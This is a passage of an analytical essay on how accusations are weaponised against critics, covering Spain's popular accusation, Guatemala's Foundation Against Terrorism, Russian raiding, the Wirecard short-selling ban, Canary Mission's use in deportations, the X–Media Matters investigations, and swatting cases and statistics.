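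The best-known user of the popular accusation is Manos Limpias ("Clean Hands"), a small right-wing organisation registered as a trade union. In April 2024 a Madrid judge opened an investigation of Begoña Gómez, the prime minister's wife, after Manos Limpias filed a complaint based on press reports. The organisation said the outlets that published the reports should answer for any that were false. Although Gómez is not a critic of Manos Limpias, a complaint like this would work equally well against one.

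The case for keeping the popular accusation is that public prosecutors may be slow to pursue people in power, because the government appoints Spain's chief prosecutor. In 2012 a small political party used the popular accusation against the managers of Bankia, a failing bank. The investigation later exposed the misuse of company credit cards, and the bank's former chairman, Rodrigo Rato, went to prison for it. Private accusers also pressed the Spanish case that led to the arrest of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, in London in 1998. Spain's public prosecutors had opposed that case.

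Spain's Supreme Court has tried to limit abuse of popular accusation while keeping its benefits. In 2007 it ruled that a popular accuser generally cannot take a case to trial if neither the public prosecutor nor a direct victim wants one. In April 2008 it made an exception for crimes that harm the public as a whole. These rulings are a sensible compromise, but they apply only after the investigation. A judge can still summon, search or arrest the target before then, so requiring some evidence at the start would probably protect critics more.

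### An ally in the prosecutor's office

Guatemala also lets private groups join some criminal cases as accusers. Human rights organisations used this right in the trial of Efraín Ríos Montt, a former dictator. A court convicted him of genocide in 2013, but a higher court annulled the verdict. The Foundation Against Terrorism has used the same right against the judges and prosecutors who handled such cases.

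The foundation's head, Méndez Ruiz, is the son of Ríos Montt's interior minister, and left-wing guerrillas kidnapped him in 1982. The foundation presents itself as defending soldiers who fought the guerrillas. It published its view of the war in paid newspaper inserts called "The Farce of Genocide", which attacked human rights defenders and former guerrillas. According to Plaza Pública, a Guatemalan news site, some of the people it named denied ever having been in the insurgency. Méndez Ruiz can fairly say that he was a victim too, and that he is using the courts as his opponents did.

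But the foundation had an ally that most private accusers lack, the attorney general's office. Consuelo Porras became attorney general in May 2018, and according to DPLF (2022), a legal rights organisation, her office allied itself with the foundation and with people accused of corruption in most of its cases against judges and prosecutors. Amnesty International (2024) found that officials who had worked on corruption cases faced many unsubstantiated complaints that stayed open. Porras's office replied that it had a duty to investigate every complaint it received, whoever the accused was, according to a report from NYU Law. That duty may explain opening a file, but it does not explain keeping one open for years or asking a judge to jail the accused.

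Rights Action reported that in 2022 the foundation announced it was the "turn" of Miguel Ángel Gálvez, a judge handling a major case about wartime disappearances. He resigned and left the country later that year. WOLA's *When Dominoes Fall* (2022) reports that 25 judges and prosecutors had gone into exile by that October. The human rights activist Helen Mack told El Faro that the foundation's side discredits people on social media and then tries to "kill you civilly through malicious litigation".

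Journalists were also targets. Police arrested José Rubén Zamora, the founder of the newspaper elPeriódico, in July 2022, and the foundation joined the case against him. The paper, which had once carried the foundation's inserts, closed in 2023. In May 2025 Zamora was in custody on charges that Human Rights Watch (2025) called spurious.

#### What happened when the ally left

Bernardo Arévalo, who had campaigned against corruption, became president in January 2024. The foundation challenged the new president of Congress in court within 12 hours, according to InSight Crime (2024). Porras stayed in office, and in April 2025 police arrested Luis Pacheco and Héctor Chaclán, two Indigenous leaders who had organised protests in 2023 against her attempts to keep Arévalo from taking power. They faced charges including terrorism and sedition, according to PBI Guatemala's *Another indigenous authority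 criminalized and prosecuted for defending democracy*. They spent 15 months in jail.

Gabriel García Luna became attorney general in May 2026. He replaced many of Porras's trusted staff and set up a commission to review cases like these (Pérez, *Guatemala's new attorney general vows to dismantle predecessor's 'repressive' legacy*, 2026). In August a court removed the foundation from the case against Pacheco and Chaclán because it had stopped attending and showed no interest (Osegueda, *Fundación Contra el Terrorismo queda fuera del proceso judicial contra Luis Pacheco*, 2026). On 11 September a judge closed the protest-related proceedings against four Indigenous leaders (Prensa Libre, *Juez Mynor Moto cierra proceso contra cuatro exdirigentes de los 48 Cantones*, 2026).

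amerika21's *Guatemala stellt Terrorverfahren gegen Indigene ein* (2026) links the closure partly to new appointments in the justice system. If that is right, the foundation's complaints were only as dangerous as the officials who acted on them. The Guatemalan evidence also points to shared aims, not bribery.

### Cases for sale in Russia

In Russia, businesspeople have paid officials to open criminal cases against their rivals. Thomas Firestone, an American prosecutor who had worked at the US embassy in Moscow, described in 2008 how this helps people take over companies. A criminal case gives the police a reason to search the target company and seize its records. The owner may go to jail while the case continues, which makes him more likely to sell the company cheaply.

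The economist Michael Rochlitz collected 312 cases of illegal corporate raiding that took place in Russia between 1999 and 2010, and found that state agencies became more involved over time. His collection can't show how common bought prosecutions are, because people who pay bribes try to hide them and many owners give in quietly.

In a speech in December 2015, Vladimir Putin said that Russian investigators had opened almost 200,000 cases of alleged economic crime in 2014, that about 15% had ended in a conviction, and that 83% of the entrepreneurs facing cases had lost all or part of their business. Some of these people were surely guilty, and an honest investigation can also ruin a company. But judging by these figures, someone who wants to take over a rival's business needs only an investigation, even if it never leads to a conviction.

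The same method can be used against journalists. In June 2019 Moscow police planted drugs on Ivan Golunov, a reporter investigating corruption in the funeral business, and arrested him. After a public outcry, the authorities dropped the case within days. A court later sent five former police officers to prison for between five and 12 years. Golunov suspected that people he was investigating had ordered his arrest, but no court has convicted anyone of ordering it.

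### Punishing false accusers

Many countries make it a crime to lie to the police, but prosecutions seem to be rare. In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service brought 5,651 prosecutions for rape and 35 for false allegations of rape over 17 months in 2011 and 2012, according to its own review. The second number is low partly because false reports of rape are uncommon, so it does not show what share of liars go unpunished. Comparable figures for false complaints against critics are hard to find.

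In the cases described here, accusers mostly went unpunished. No court convicted anyone of framing Cooper, and FIDH does not record any penalty for Thammakaset. Prosecutors have to prove that an accuser knew the complaint was false, which is difficult if he can point to a real event or a lawyer's advice. They may also have to admit that the accuser fooled them. An official who took a bribe or shared the accuser's aims has even less reason to investigate.

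Harsher penalties for false complaints could make matters worse. Thammakaset prosecuted 14 of its workers for giving false information to an official after they reported the company to Thailand's human rights commission. Some details they gave were inaccurate, but the court dismissed the case in July 2018 because they had complained in good faith. By then the case had lasted 21 months.

Farrington and Kaewjullakarn recommend letting courts award costs and damages against abusive accusers, with penalties where appropriate. This would give targets some money back without jailing anyone for a mistaken report. Since March 2025, Thailand has also protected people who give information to its anti-corruption commission in good faith from civil, criminal and disciplinary liability. The protection does not cover workers who report their employer to a labour inspector.

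## Complaints and tip-offs to regulators

Someone who wants to hurt a critic can also report her to the agency that licenses her, regulates her employer or decides whether she may stay in the country. Most agencies cannot send anyone to prison, but they can demand years of records, take away a licence or, in immigration cases, arrest people, often without a judge's approval.

### How agencies handle complaints

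Agencies rely on outsiders because they have too few staff to watch everyone they regulate. The US Education Department's Office for Civil Rights, for example, enforces anti-discrimination law in schools and colleges that receive federal money. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the office oversees equality in college sports mainly by investigating complaints. At 40% of colleges, women's share of athletes differed greatly from their share of students in 2021–22, and the college offered no more varsity sports for women than 12 years earlier. An office that waits for complaints will leave many possible violations uninvestigated, and the people who complain have a lot of influence over which colleges it examines.

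Agencies differ in how much they must do about a complaint. Catherine Lhamon, who ran the civil rights office under President Biden, said it investigated every complaint within its jurisdiction, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and most financial regulators can choose which complaints to pursue, so an instigator who wants to use one of them against a critic needs an official who finds the complaint convincing or useful.

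Complaining is usually free and requires no lawyer, and the complainant owes nothing if the agency finds no violation. Agencies also tend to keep complainants' names secret, because employees who report their employer could lose their jobs. Even a mild grudge may therefore be enough to prompt a complaint. But the complainant does not control the case and cannot make the agency act, and its officials may start looking into his affairs too.

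### Wirecard

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, was once one of Germany's most admired technology firms. On 30 January 2019 the Financial Times (FT) published the first of three reports about suspected accounting fraud at the company, and its shares fell sharply. Wirecard called the allegations "defamatory", according to Expatica, and said it would take legal action.

Wirecard also told the authorities that it was the victim of a plot. According to Jungle World, a German weekly, its lawyer, Franz Enderle, told prosecutors in Munich that the FT was working with short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. He soon added that the news agency Bloomberg was blackmailing Wirecard. On Friday 15 February, the prosecutors sent a fax to BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, describing an alleged threat by Bloomberg to publish negative reports unless Wirecard paid €6 million, according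 to an account of the later parliamentary inquiry published by the shareholders' association SdK (2021).

The following Monday, BaFin banned investors from taking new short positions in Wirecard for two months (BaFin's *Wirecard AG* (2019)). It had never done this for a single company, according to BloombergQuint's *Germany Bans New Wirecard Short Sales in Unprecedented Move*. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which has to give an opinion on such bans, supported this one. ESMA said the price swings threatened confidence in the German market and could spread, and noted that the shares' volatility had roughly doubled in ten days (BusinessLIVE's *Germany bans Wirecard ‘shorting’ as prosecutors probe journalist* (2019)).

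Wirecard's market value rose by 16% after the ban, as The Economist's *Shooting the messenger* reported. The ban may have caused part of the rise simply by removing some sellers. Investors could also see that the regulator suspected the company's critics more than the company.

In April BaFin went further and filed criminal complaints against short sellers and two FT journalists, Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma. It suspected a "short attack", a scheme to push down the price and profit from the fall (Bloomberg Law's *BaFin Asks Prosecutors to Investigate Wirecard Short Sellers* (2019)). Almost two months earlier, surveillance staff at the Frankfurt stock exchange had reviewed more than half of the trading in Wirecard and found no clear evidence of wrongdoing (Bloomberg's *Wirecard Regulator Pursued Critics After a Probe Found Nothing* (2021)). Bloomberg had an interest in the story because Wirecard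 had accused it too, but it acknowledged that BaFin could see trading data that the exchange could not.

In June 2020 Wirecard said that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold was missing, and it filed for insolvency within days. Prosecutors dropped their investigations of the journalists, including the one BaFin had asked for, according to a newsletter by the German MP Lothar Binding (2020).

#### Why BaFin believed the company

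BaFin's main defence was that prosecutors had told it about the alleged blackmail. According to SdK, members of parliament who investigated the affair thought BaFin was trying to shift the blame for its own misjudgement. Jungle World says there was no credible evidence for the claims when the prosecutors passed them on. Wirecard's accusation still seems to have gained authority as it moved from one office to the next. The fax came from prosecutors, so BaFin could treat it as official information. ESMA then assessed a ban that BaFin had proposed and explained.

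BaFin also had a precedent in mind. In 2008 SdK itself had accused Wirecard of wrongdoing, and courts later jailed two SdK managers who had been betting against the shares. Binding writes that this made Wirecard look like the victim of a smear campaign. BaFin again had some reason for suspicion in 2019, because a potential investor said he had known in advance that an FT article was coming. A regulator could reasonably have investigated that, but the investor's claim did not justify treating the FT's reporting as part of a crime while doing much less to check whether it was true.

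Officials may have had personal reasons to trust the company. ESMA (2020) criticised BaFin for knowing too little about its employees' shareholdings, and found that some staff responsible for policing market abuse had been trading in Wirecard (Gulf Times). Nobody has shown that this influenced the ban or the complaints. ESMA's review considered neither, as Giegold, a Green member of the European Parliament, pointed out. ESMA therefore did not have to reassess a ban it had endorsed.

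Opposition parties held Olaf Scholz, the finance minister, politically responsible for BaFin's failure (Euronews, 2021). They had a motive to blame him because he was running for chancellor, but BaFin did come under his ministry.

Wirecard's story convinced officials for a while because it was partly plausible. Short sellers do sometimes spread rumours, and in the company's account, officials could protect German investors by acting against foreign speculators. The deception could not last indefinitely, because BaFin could only delay the company's critics and the money was still missing.

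### A list of student protesters

BaFin seems to have been honestly mistaken. An instigator has much less persuading to do when officials already want to act.

Since 2015 an anonymous website called Canary Mission has published profiles of students and academics it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel or Jews. Many are pro-Palestinian activists. In March 2025, US immigration officials began using the site to look for foreigners they could deport.

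The government's use of Canary Mission, a pro-Israel website, came out in a lawsuit brought by the American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association. At the trial in July 2025, Peter Hatch, a senior intelligence official in the Department of Homeland Security, said his staff had to review more than 5,000 names from the site. He had earlier estimated that it supplied over 75% of the protesters' names his staff received (Lybrand, *Pro-Israel website was used to find names of student protesters to investigate*). Hatch moved analysts from units that dealt with terrorism, trade and cybercrime to do the work (Courthouse News, *Terrorism units reassigned to target student protesters*, 2025).

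The analysts wrote reports on about 200 people. Andre Watson, another Homeland Security official, could then refer someone to the State Department, and he approved every referral that reached him, according to AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees'/Cross-Appellants' Principal and Response Brief* (2026). John Armstrong, who ran the State Department's visa bureau, could cancel a student's visa himself. For permanent residents, he made a recommendation to Marco Rubio, the secretary of state.

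The whole process took two days for Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had helped lead protests at Columbia University. On 6 March analysts finished their report, which included an article from Canary Mission and recorded no criminal history. Watson signed the referral on 7 March, citing concern about Hamas-written flyers at a recent protest, though there was no evidence that Khalil had handed any out. On 8 March Armstrong wrote his recommendation, relying only on the referral and the report. Rubio approved it the same day, and agents arrested Khalil that evening. The report on Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, contained her Canary Mission profile and an opinion piece she had co-written for the student newspaper.

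Hatch said his analysts did not treat Canary Mission as an authority and did their own research. AAUP says the referrals repeated outsiders' unverified allegations as fact. Both could be right, because an analyst can confirm that someone attended a protest without establishing that the protest supported Hamas. Armstrong had received no guidance on what counted as antisemitism and used his own understanding. He thought calling Israel an apartheid state could be a reason to deport someone.

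#### What the testimony shows about coordination

The testimony proves that officials used Canary Mission's list, but not that Canary Mission asked them to. Hatch said his office did not work with the people behind the site and that he did not know who they were. Canary Mission denied collaborating with any government agency, according to JTA's *Deportation filing confirms that Trump officials used Canary Mission list* (2025). Another group, Betar US, said it had given the government a list of people to deport. The Department of Homeland Security denied working with either group, although Hatch later testified that some names had come from Betar.

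So Canary Mission may never have filed a complaint. It published accusations in a form that officials could easily search, and officials found and used them on their own. A group that publishes accusations this way takes even less risk than an ordinary complainant, because it makes no statement to an agency and can truthfully deny having reported anyone.

The timing suggests that the officials mattered more than the website. The profiles had been public for about ten years. Hatch had held his job since 2019, had not heard of the site before March 2025, and could not recall a previous request to review protest activity. But a new government had taken office in January 2025. That month President Trump signed two executive orders, one on foreigners who threaten national security and one on antisemitism, and promised to deport foreigners who had joined what he called "pro-jihadist protests".

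The government says it was protecting Jewish students from harassment and keeping out people who support terrorists. Armstrong testified that officials who get such decisions wrong could miss the next 9/11. Some protests involved occupied buildings and intimidation, and the government has wide powers over visas. But Rubio's memorandum on Khalil relied on his part in "antisemitic protests and disruptive activities", not on violence or money for Hamas.

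In September 2025, Judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting a few people "with the goal of tamping down pro-Palestinian student protests". In January 2026 he declared the policy unlawful and set it aside. He also ordered that if a member of either association challenged a change to their immigration status in court, judges should presume the change was retribution unless the government proved otherwise. An appeals court has suspended that part of the order, which AAUP says it never requested and does not defend.

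Both sides have appealed. The AAUP did so because it wants an injunction. The government filed its latest brief on 29 October 2026 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Government's Response and Reply*, 2026). The court has not yet set a date for argument, according to the institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*.

In *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), another federal judge, Noël Wise, held in August 2026 that the legal provisions the government relies on to cancel visas and deport students over their speech are unconstitutional. Wise wrote, "In the United States, freedom of speech belongs to the people" (quoted in Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*).

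### X, Media Matters and three government investigations

In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, reported that ads for major brands were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts on X. Several companies paused their advertising. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised a "thermonuclear" lawsuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*.

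*Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), an order by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how quickly state officials became involved in the dispute between X and Media Matters. Missouri's attorney general replied to a social media post within a few hours, saying that his team was looking into the matter. The next day, 20 November, X sued Media Matters and Eric Hananoki, the reporter who wrote the article, and the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced an investigation under a consumer protection law. Within another 24 hours, Paxton had demanded a large number of records, including Media Matters' communications with possible sources at X. He also called the group a "radical anti-free speech organization" and encouraged other states to examine it.

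X accused Media Matters of manipulating the platform to produce the embarrassing combinations of posts and advertisements. If this is true, the report misled readers about how often ordinary users would see them. X's subsidiaries also sued in Ireland and Singapore. The dispute resembles X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, except that state attorneys general were not also investigating the Center.

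Media Matters won preliminary injunctions against both states' demands. In May 2025 the FTC also demanded its budgets, internal communications and evidence of coordination with other groups. By then Musk had become a senior adviser to President Trump.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was investigating whether organisations had illegally colluded to keep advertising away from news outlets and platforms (Ferguson, in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*). The investigation had a basis in existing law, since competing companies can break antitrust law by agreeing to a boycott. The FTC also sent demands to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which rate the reliability of news sites, and it eventually settled with three advertising agencies. These actions support Ferguson's account of a wider investigation. But all three organisations that received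 these demands had published assessments that conservatives disliked, and Ferguson had publicly accused the Global Disinformation Index of censorship before he became chair.

In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters. She found that the group was likely to prove the agency had acted with "retaliatory animus" (MediaPost's *FTC Media Matters Probe Likely Violates 1st Amendment, Judge Says*). In October two of three appeal judges refused to suspend her order. They noted that the FTC had not told Media Matters which law the group might have broken, but left open the possibility that the agency could show a legitimate reason.

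The FTC withdrew its demand to Media Matters in April 2026, saying that the settlement with the advertising agencies had resolved the matter. Media Matters dropped its case in May after the FTC agreed never to send it a substantially similar demand, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025).

Media Matters describes the lawsuits and investigations as one campaign. The speed of the states' reactions shows that their attorneys general were following the dispute and publicly took X's side. No public document shows that Musk or X privately asked Paxton or the FTC to act, and they may not have needed to. Paxton could read Musk's posts, and investigating Media Matters was popular with his own supporters. Musk's job in the White House is not evidence that he made a private request to the FTC, though it makes one easier to imagine.

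The target's costs are much the same whether or not its opponents coordinate. Media Matters had to pay to defend itself against X and the states at the same time. It laid off staff in 2024, a year before the FTC became involved, and the media newsletter Status attributed the layoffs partly to pressure from Musk.

### Complaints against election lawyers

Media Matters' founder, David Brock, has also been on the complaining side. In 2022 he advised The 65 Project, a group that files complaints against lawyers who tried to overturn the result of the 2020 US presidential election. The group is named after the 65 lawsuits those lawyers brought. Axios reported in March 2022 that it planned to file complaints against 111 lawyers in 26 states. Anyone can complain to the state authorities that discipline lawyers, which can reprimand a lawyer, suspend her or take away her licence.

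The group says it is holding lawyers to their professional duties. Judges had rejected nearly all the lawsuits, many for lack of evidence. Lawyers may not knowingly make false claims to a court, and disciplinary authorities seldom learn about violations unless someone reports them. At least one of the complaints concerned a real violation. Jenna Ellis, a legal adviser to Trump's campaign, admitted in 2023 that she had made ten misrepresentations about the election, and a Colorado judge publicly censured her.

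Critics call the project intimidation. They worry that lawyers will refuse to represent an unpopular candidate in the next disputed election, even if the candidate has a good case. Brock gave them strong evidence when he told Axios that the aim was partly to shame the lawyers and "make them toxic in their communities and in their firms". He also thought that less prominent lawyers were more vulnerable.

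The complaints fit the definition of lawfare, but that does not make them wrong. Ellis's case shows that a complainant can want to hurt an opponent and still be right about her conduct. It is fairer to object to the publicity. An authority can reject a complaint if the lawyer behaved properly, but a campaign to make her toxic punishes her before the authority has ruled. Filing the same complaints confidentially and announcing only the findings would have served the group's stated purpose with much less harm to lawyers who had done nothing improper.

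People also tend to judge such complaints by who is using them. In March 2025, President Trump told his attorney general to seek disciplinary action against lawyers who bring frivolous cases against the government. Many supporters of The 65 Project saw that as an attack on the legal profession.

### One person, 7,339 complaints

One person can also affect an agency by filing many complaints. In the 2022 fiscal year, the Education Department's civil rights office received 18,804 complaints, more than double the previous year's 8,935. One person filed 7,339 of the 2022 complaints, about 20 a day and 39% of the total (Education Week (2023)). According to figures in K-12 Dive, sex discrimination overtook disability as the most common subject of complaints that year, and this person filed more than three-quarters of the sex discrimination complaints.

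The same person had filed more than 6,000 complaints in 2016 about sex discrimination in school sports. Lhamon said the complaints were "sometimes founded" but took her staff "a very substantial amount of time". In 2023, one individual filed 5,590 complaints of sex discrimination (CSBA's *OCR handled a record number of complaints in FY 2023*).

This person does not seem to be punishing critics. GAO's findings suggest many colleges do have a problem with women's sports, and someone who checks published figures for thousands of schools may just be doing work the government does not do. The office also coped better than one might expect. It resolved 16,515 complaints in 2022, then its second-highest annual total, probably because many of this person's complaints were alike.

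But the office had started the Biden administration with 915 cases that were at least four years old, according to the U.S. Department of Education. A parent whose disabled child is not getting lessons has to compete for the same investigators. An instigator could exploit an agency's duty to investigate by flooding one target with complaints or by keeping the staff too busy to look into his own conduct. Software that drafts complaints would make either much easier.

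### Safeguards and what they cost

#### Identity checks

Requiring complainants to identify themselves would discourage some malicious reports, especially from people with a known quarrel with the target. It would also discourage honest employees who don't trust an agency to keep their names secret. As a compromise, the US Securities and Exchange Commission lets whistleblowers who want a reward stay anonymous if a lawyer verifies their identity and submits the tip for them. This approach would work less well for people who may struggle to find a lawyer, such as a warehouse worker reporting a blocked fire exit.

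Identity checks would have done little in the cases described here. Wirecard's lawyer went to the prosecutors openly, and X's ownership was well known. Canary Mission's operators are anonymous, but officials used the website anyway, so they probably would not have asked for identification.

#### Penalties for knowing falsehoods

The European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their reports were true, and requires member states to punish those who knowingly report falsehoods. This distinction seems right, because it protects people who make honest mistakes. As with false criminal complaints, it is hard to prove what the complainant knew.

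Penalties for false tips also do little to deter people who have more to lose from the truth. Wirecard's executives faced long prison sentences if anyone discovered the missing money, so a penalty for a false tip would hardly have worried them. And a powerful employer can use these penalties against the people they were meant to protect, as the Thai poultry company Thammakaset did when it prosecuted workers for reporting it.

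#### Telling the target

An agency that tells the target about an accusation and waits for an answer will catch some errors. Khalil could have replied that he had not distributed the flyers. But a company committing fraud could respond to the notice by destroying documents and working out who had talked. In a small office, even a summary without names may identify the whistleblower.

Agencies can avoid much of this by investigating quietly at first and telling the target before they impose any penalty. They would need an exception for emergencies, and a determined official would be tempted to overuse it. In Khalil's case, the government could have claimed that warning him would let him go into hiding. Another student, Yunseo Chung, did go into hiding, and she went to court before agents could arrest her and won an order that stopped them. Her case suggests that even a little notice can be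 valuable.

#### A second reviewer

When another official reviews a decision, honest whistleblowers face little more than some delay and one more person who may know their name. But the review is useless if the reviewer reads the same file and trusts whoever wrote it. ESMA reviewed BaFin's ban and approved it. Watson, Armstrong and Rubio all reviewed the work of Hatch's analysts, and none of them needed to look at the evidence behind it. A useful reviewer has to see the original evidence, hear from the target and be free to refuse approval without damaging their career.

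In the American cases, judges came closest to this. They heard both sides, and the officials they ruled against could not dismiss them. But judges usually get involved only after an agency has acted and only if the target can afford to sue.

#### Limits on volume

In March 2018 the Education Department's civil rights office adopted a rule telling its staff to dismiss complaints that continued a pattern of earlier ones against many schools, or that placed an unreasonable burden on the office. Disability groups and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People sued, because the rule would have shut out people who had found the same real violation in hundreds of places. The office dropped the rule that November. Grouping similar complaints and investigating a sample first would save much of the time spent on them without turning anyone away.

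#### Making the agency explain itself

The appeal judges in the Media Matters case noted that the FTC had not said which law it thought might have been broken. Their remark suggests a safeguard with fewer drawbacks, which is to make an agency name the suspected violation before it demands records. This would not expose whistleblowers, because the agency could name the violation without revealing where its information came from. A judge could also test the stated suspicion early on. NewsGuard had handed over more than 41,000 pages and taken part in at least ten working sessions with FTC staff before the agency withdrew its demand.

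## Swatting, or false emergency calls

Swatters make false emergency calls to get police sent to someone's address. They exploit the fact that emergency dispatchers have to decide almost at once, while courts, prosecutors and regulators have time to check an accusation, even if they often don't. The name comes from SWAT (special weapons and tactics) teams, the heavily armed police units that callers in the United States hope to send.

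### Why police go before anyone has checked

A dispatcher can make two mistakes, which are to ignore a real emergency or to send armed officers to a hoax. Let p be the chance that a call is true, L the loss if police ignore a real emergency, and H the harm that an armed response does when the call is false. Sending officers is the better choice if

pL > (1 − p)H,

which is the same as

p > H / (H + L).

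If ignoring a real shooting is 100 times as bad as sending officers to a false report, the dispatcher should send them whenever the call has more than about a 1% chance of being true.

Even reports of school shootings, which are usually false, seem to pass that test. The FBI counted 34 active-shooter incidents in the United States in 2025, up from 24 in 2024, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026). Callers made more than 850 verified hoax calls about schools in the 2023–24 school year, according to the *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) from the Public Safety Threat Alliance, which shares information about threats among emergency services. If all 34 real incidents had happened at schools, and hoaxes had continued at the same rate, about 4% of the reports would have been true, which is a rough figure but well above 1%.

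If the number of real incidents stayed the same, there would have to be more than 3,400 hoaxes a year before the chance that a call was real fell below 1%. On these assumptions, police would then do better to wait for a second call. Enough hoaxes could therefore make it harder for people in real danger to get help.

David Riedman, who studies school shootings, thinks police should already be ignoring obvious hoaxes. He points out in *What is swatting and is it getting worse?* that a real school shooting immediately brings a flood of emergency calls. An August 2026 FBI notice also lists a lone call among the signs of a hoax. The argument is good when the reported target is a crowded campus, although the first call about a real shooting also arrives alone. But someone who wants to scare a critic is likely to send the police to a private home, where the argument is much weaker because one frightened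 relative may be the only witness.

The formula also leaves out how officers choose to behave when they arrive, which matters a great deal. They can surround a house with rifles raised, or they can phone the occupants first and look for signs that anything is wrong. A dispatcher can keep checking the story while the officers drive, without delaying them. In Governing, a magazine about state and local government, a dispatch trainer named Chaffin says that a dispatcher will send a team in every case but can tell the team about anything that seemed odd.

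A dispatcher's doubts about a call do not necessarily reduce the police response. In October 2025 a caller reported a shooter at a high school in Fairfield, Ohio, and a dispatcher remarked, "I think this kid's messing". Police still arrived in force and the school briefly locked down, according to the Dayton Daily News' *Fairfield swatting 911 call* (2025). Police arrested a juvenile for making the call.

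### Calls made for money or sport

On 28 December 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed Andrew Finch when he came to his front door. Two Call of Duty video game players, Casey Viner and Shane Gaskill, had quarrelled online. Gaskill gave Viner his former address, where Finch, who had nothing to do with the game or the quarrel, was living. Viner passed the address to Tyler Barriss, who made hoax calls for the thrill and the notoriety. From Los Angeles, Barriss told Wichita police that he had shot his father and was holding the rest of his family at gunpoint.

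Barriss pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 20 years in prison. Viner got 15 months and Gaskill got 18 months. The case shows how little control a caller has over the harm he causes. Barriss could start an armed response from more than a thousand miles away, but neither he nor the officers knew who lived in the house.

In April 2020 Mark Herring, a 60-year-old man in Tennessee, had a fatal heart attack after a hoax call sent police to his home. A group had been trying to make him give up his Twitter username, @Tennessee. Shane Sonderman, who had shared Herring's address, received five years in prison. The publication Governing counted two deaths associated with swatting. Few calls end in death, but every call exposes the people at the address and the officers to that risk.

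Alan Filion, a teenager from California, sold swatting calls and advertised his services and prices on social media. Between August 2022 and January 2024 he made more than 375 swatting and threat calls, about five a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*. His targets included schools, universities, religious institutions, government officials and many private individuals. In some cases, officers entered homes with their weapons drawn and detained the people inside. The department attributes the calls to "profit and recreation". In February 2025 a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

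In August 2025, just as students were returning, hoax callers reported active shooters at one American university after another. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports*, a group called Purgatory made hoax calls to at least ten universities in five days. The callers often said the shooter was in a library, and several played gunshot sounds. Police found no threat at any of the ten, but nearly all the calls led to lockdowns or panic. At the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, it took about an hour to establish that nothing had happened.

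In April 2026, federal prosecutors announced charges against a juvenile over some of these calls (U.S. Department of Justice, *Charges Announced Against Member of Online Cybercriminal Group “Purgatory”*). Officials said the suspect chose institutions at random and had no connection with any of them, according to CBS News' *Juvenile charged with swatting call at Villanova University, other institutions in Pennsylvania*.

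In July 2026 a court sentenced Callum Dare, a 26-year-old Welshman, to two years and three months in prison for a fraud offence and for encouraging hoax emergency calls, none of which he made himself. Dare was an administrator of Doxbin, a site where people publish other people's private information. He urged others to make hoax calls and put together montages of emergency crews responding to them, according to SC Media's *Man sentenced for role in swatting attacks* (2026). One hoaxer told Los Angeles police that there were bombs under chairs at the University of California. Another told a journalist in Cardiff, who was not the target, that there were nail bombs and hostages at a hotel, and police closed part of the city centre. A prosecutor said that Dare had acted "for his own thrills", according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *South Wales man sentenced for encouraging "swatting"*.

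### Calls against public figures and critics

The largest known series of swatting calls against American politicians began on 24 December 2023 and lasted into January. According to the U.S. Secret Service (2025), the victims included at least 25 members of Congress or their relatives, at least 27 current or former state officials or their relatives, 13 senior federal law enforcement officials, journalists, and several cabinet members and judges.

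The organisers seem to have done this mainly for fun, although it looks like political intimidation. Thomasz Szabo, a Romanian who ran online chat groups, told an associate to choose targets from both parties because "we are not on any side". Prosecutors said that he and his followers found more "entertainment value" in swatting than in ordinary online trolling because they could often see its effects in the real world. Filion also took part. Kunzelman (2026) reported in *Romanian man sentenced to prison for swatting spree* that Szabo was sentenced to four years in prison in April 2026, when the case against his Serbian co-defendant, Nemanja Radovanovic, was still open.

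Other callers have had political aims. NPR (2024) reported that swatting began among gamers about 15 years earlier and then spread to extremists, who used it to intimidate and harass people. In 2021 an American court sentenced John Cameron Denton, a former leader of the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division, to 41 months in prison for his part in a swatting conspiracy. The targets included the news organisation ProPublica and one of its journalists. Denton was angry that ProPublica had published his name and described his role in the group. His is the clearest case here of someone using swatting to punish a critic.

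Some of the calls made for money may also have targeted critics. A seller like Filion only needs an address, and his customer could be a gamer who lost a match or a businessman angry about an article. The court records describe Filion's motives but contain little about his customers' motives. The FBI says callers used to pick people they personally disliked but have shifted towards schools, hospitals, government offices and other public buildings, often targeting many places at once. Attacks on critics may therefore be a small and shrinking share of the total, but nobody has counted them separately.

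### How many calls there are

Nobody knows how many swatting calls Americans make in a year. There was no official count before 2023. A former FBI agent cited by Fox News estimated about 400 incidents in 2011 and more than 1,000 in 2019.

In May 2023 the FBI set up a national database to track swatting. Police agencies and regional intelligence centres can choose to take part, according to an FBI flyer (2023). Participants logged 129 incidents in about the first two months, according to ABC News' *FBI creates a national database to track swatting*. A voluntary database can help police notice that the same caller has targeted several places, but the number of incidents it records depends heavily on how many agencies use it.

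The best recent figures come from a survey that the Public Safety Threat Alliance and APCO International, an association for emergency communications staff, ran between December 2025 and January 2026. They received 766 responses about the previous year.

| Swatting incidents in the past year | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 65 |
| 1 to 5 | 473 |
| 6 to 10 | 100 |
| More than 10 | 68 |
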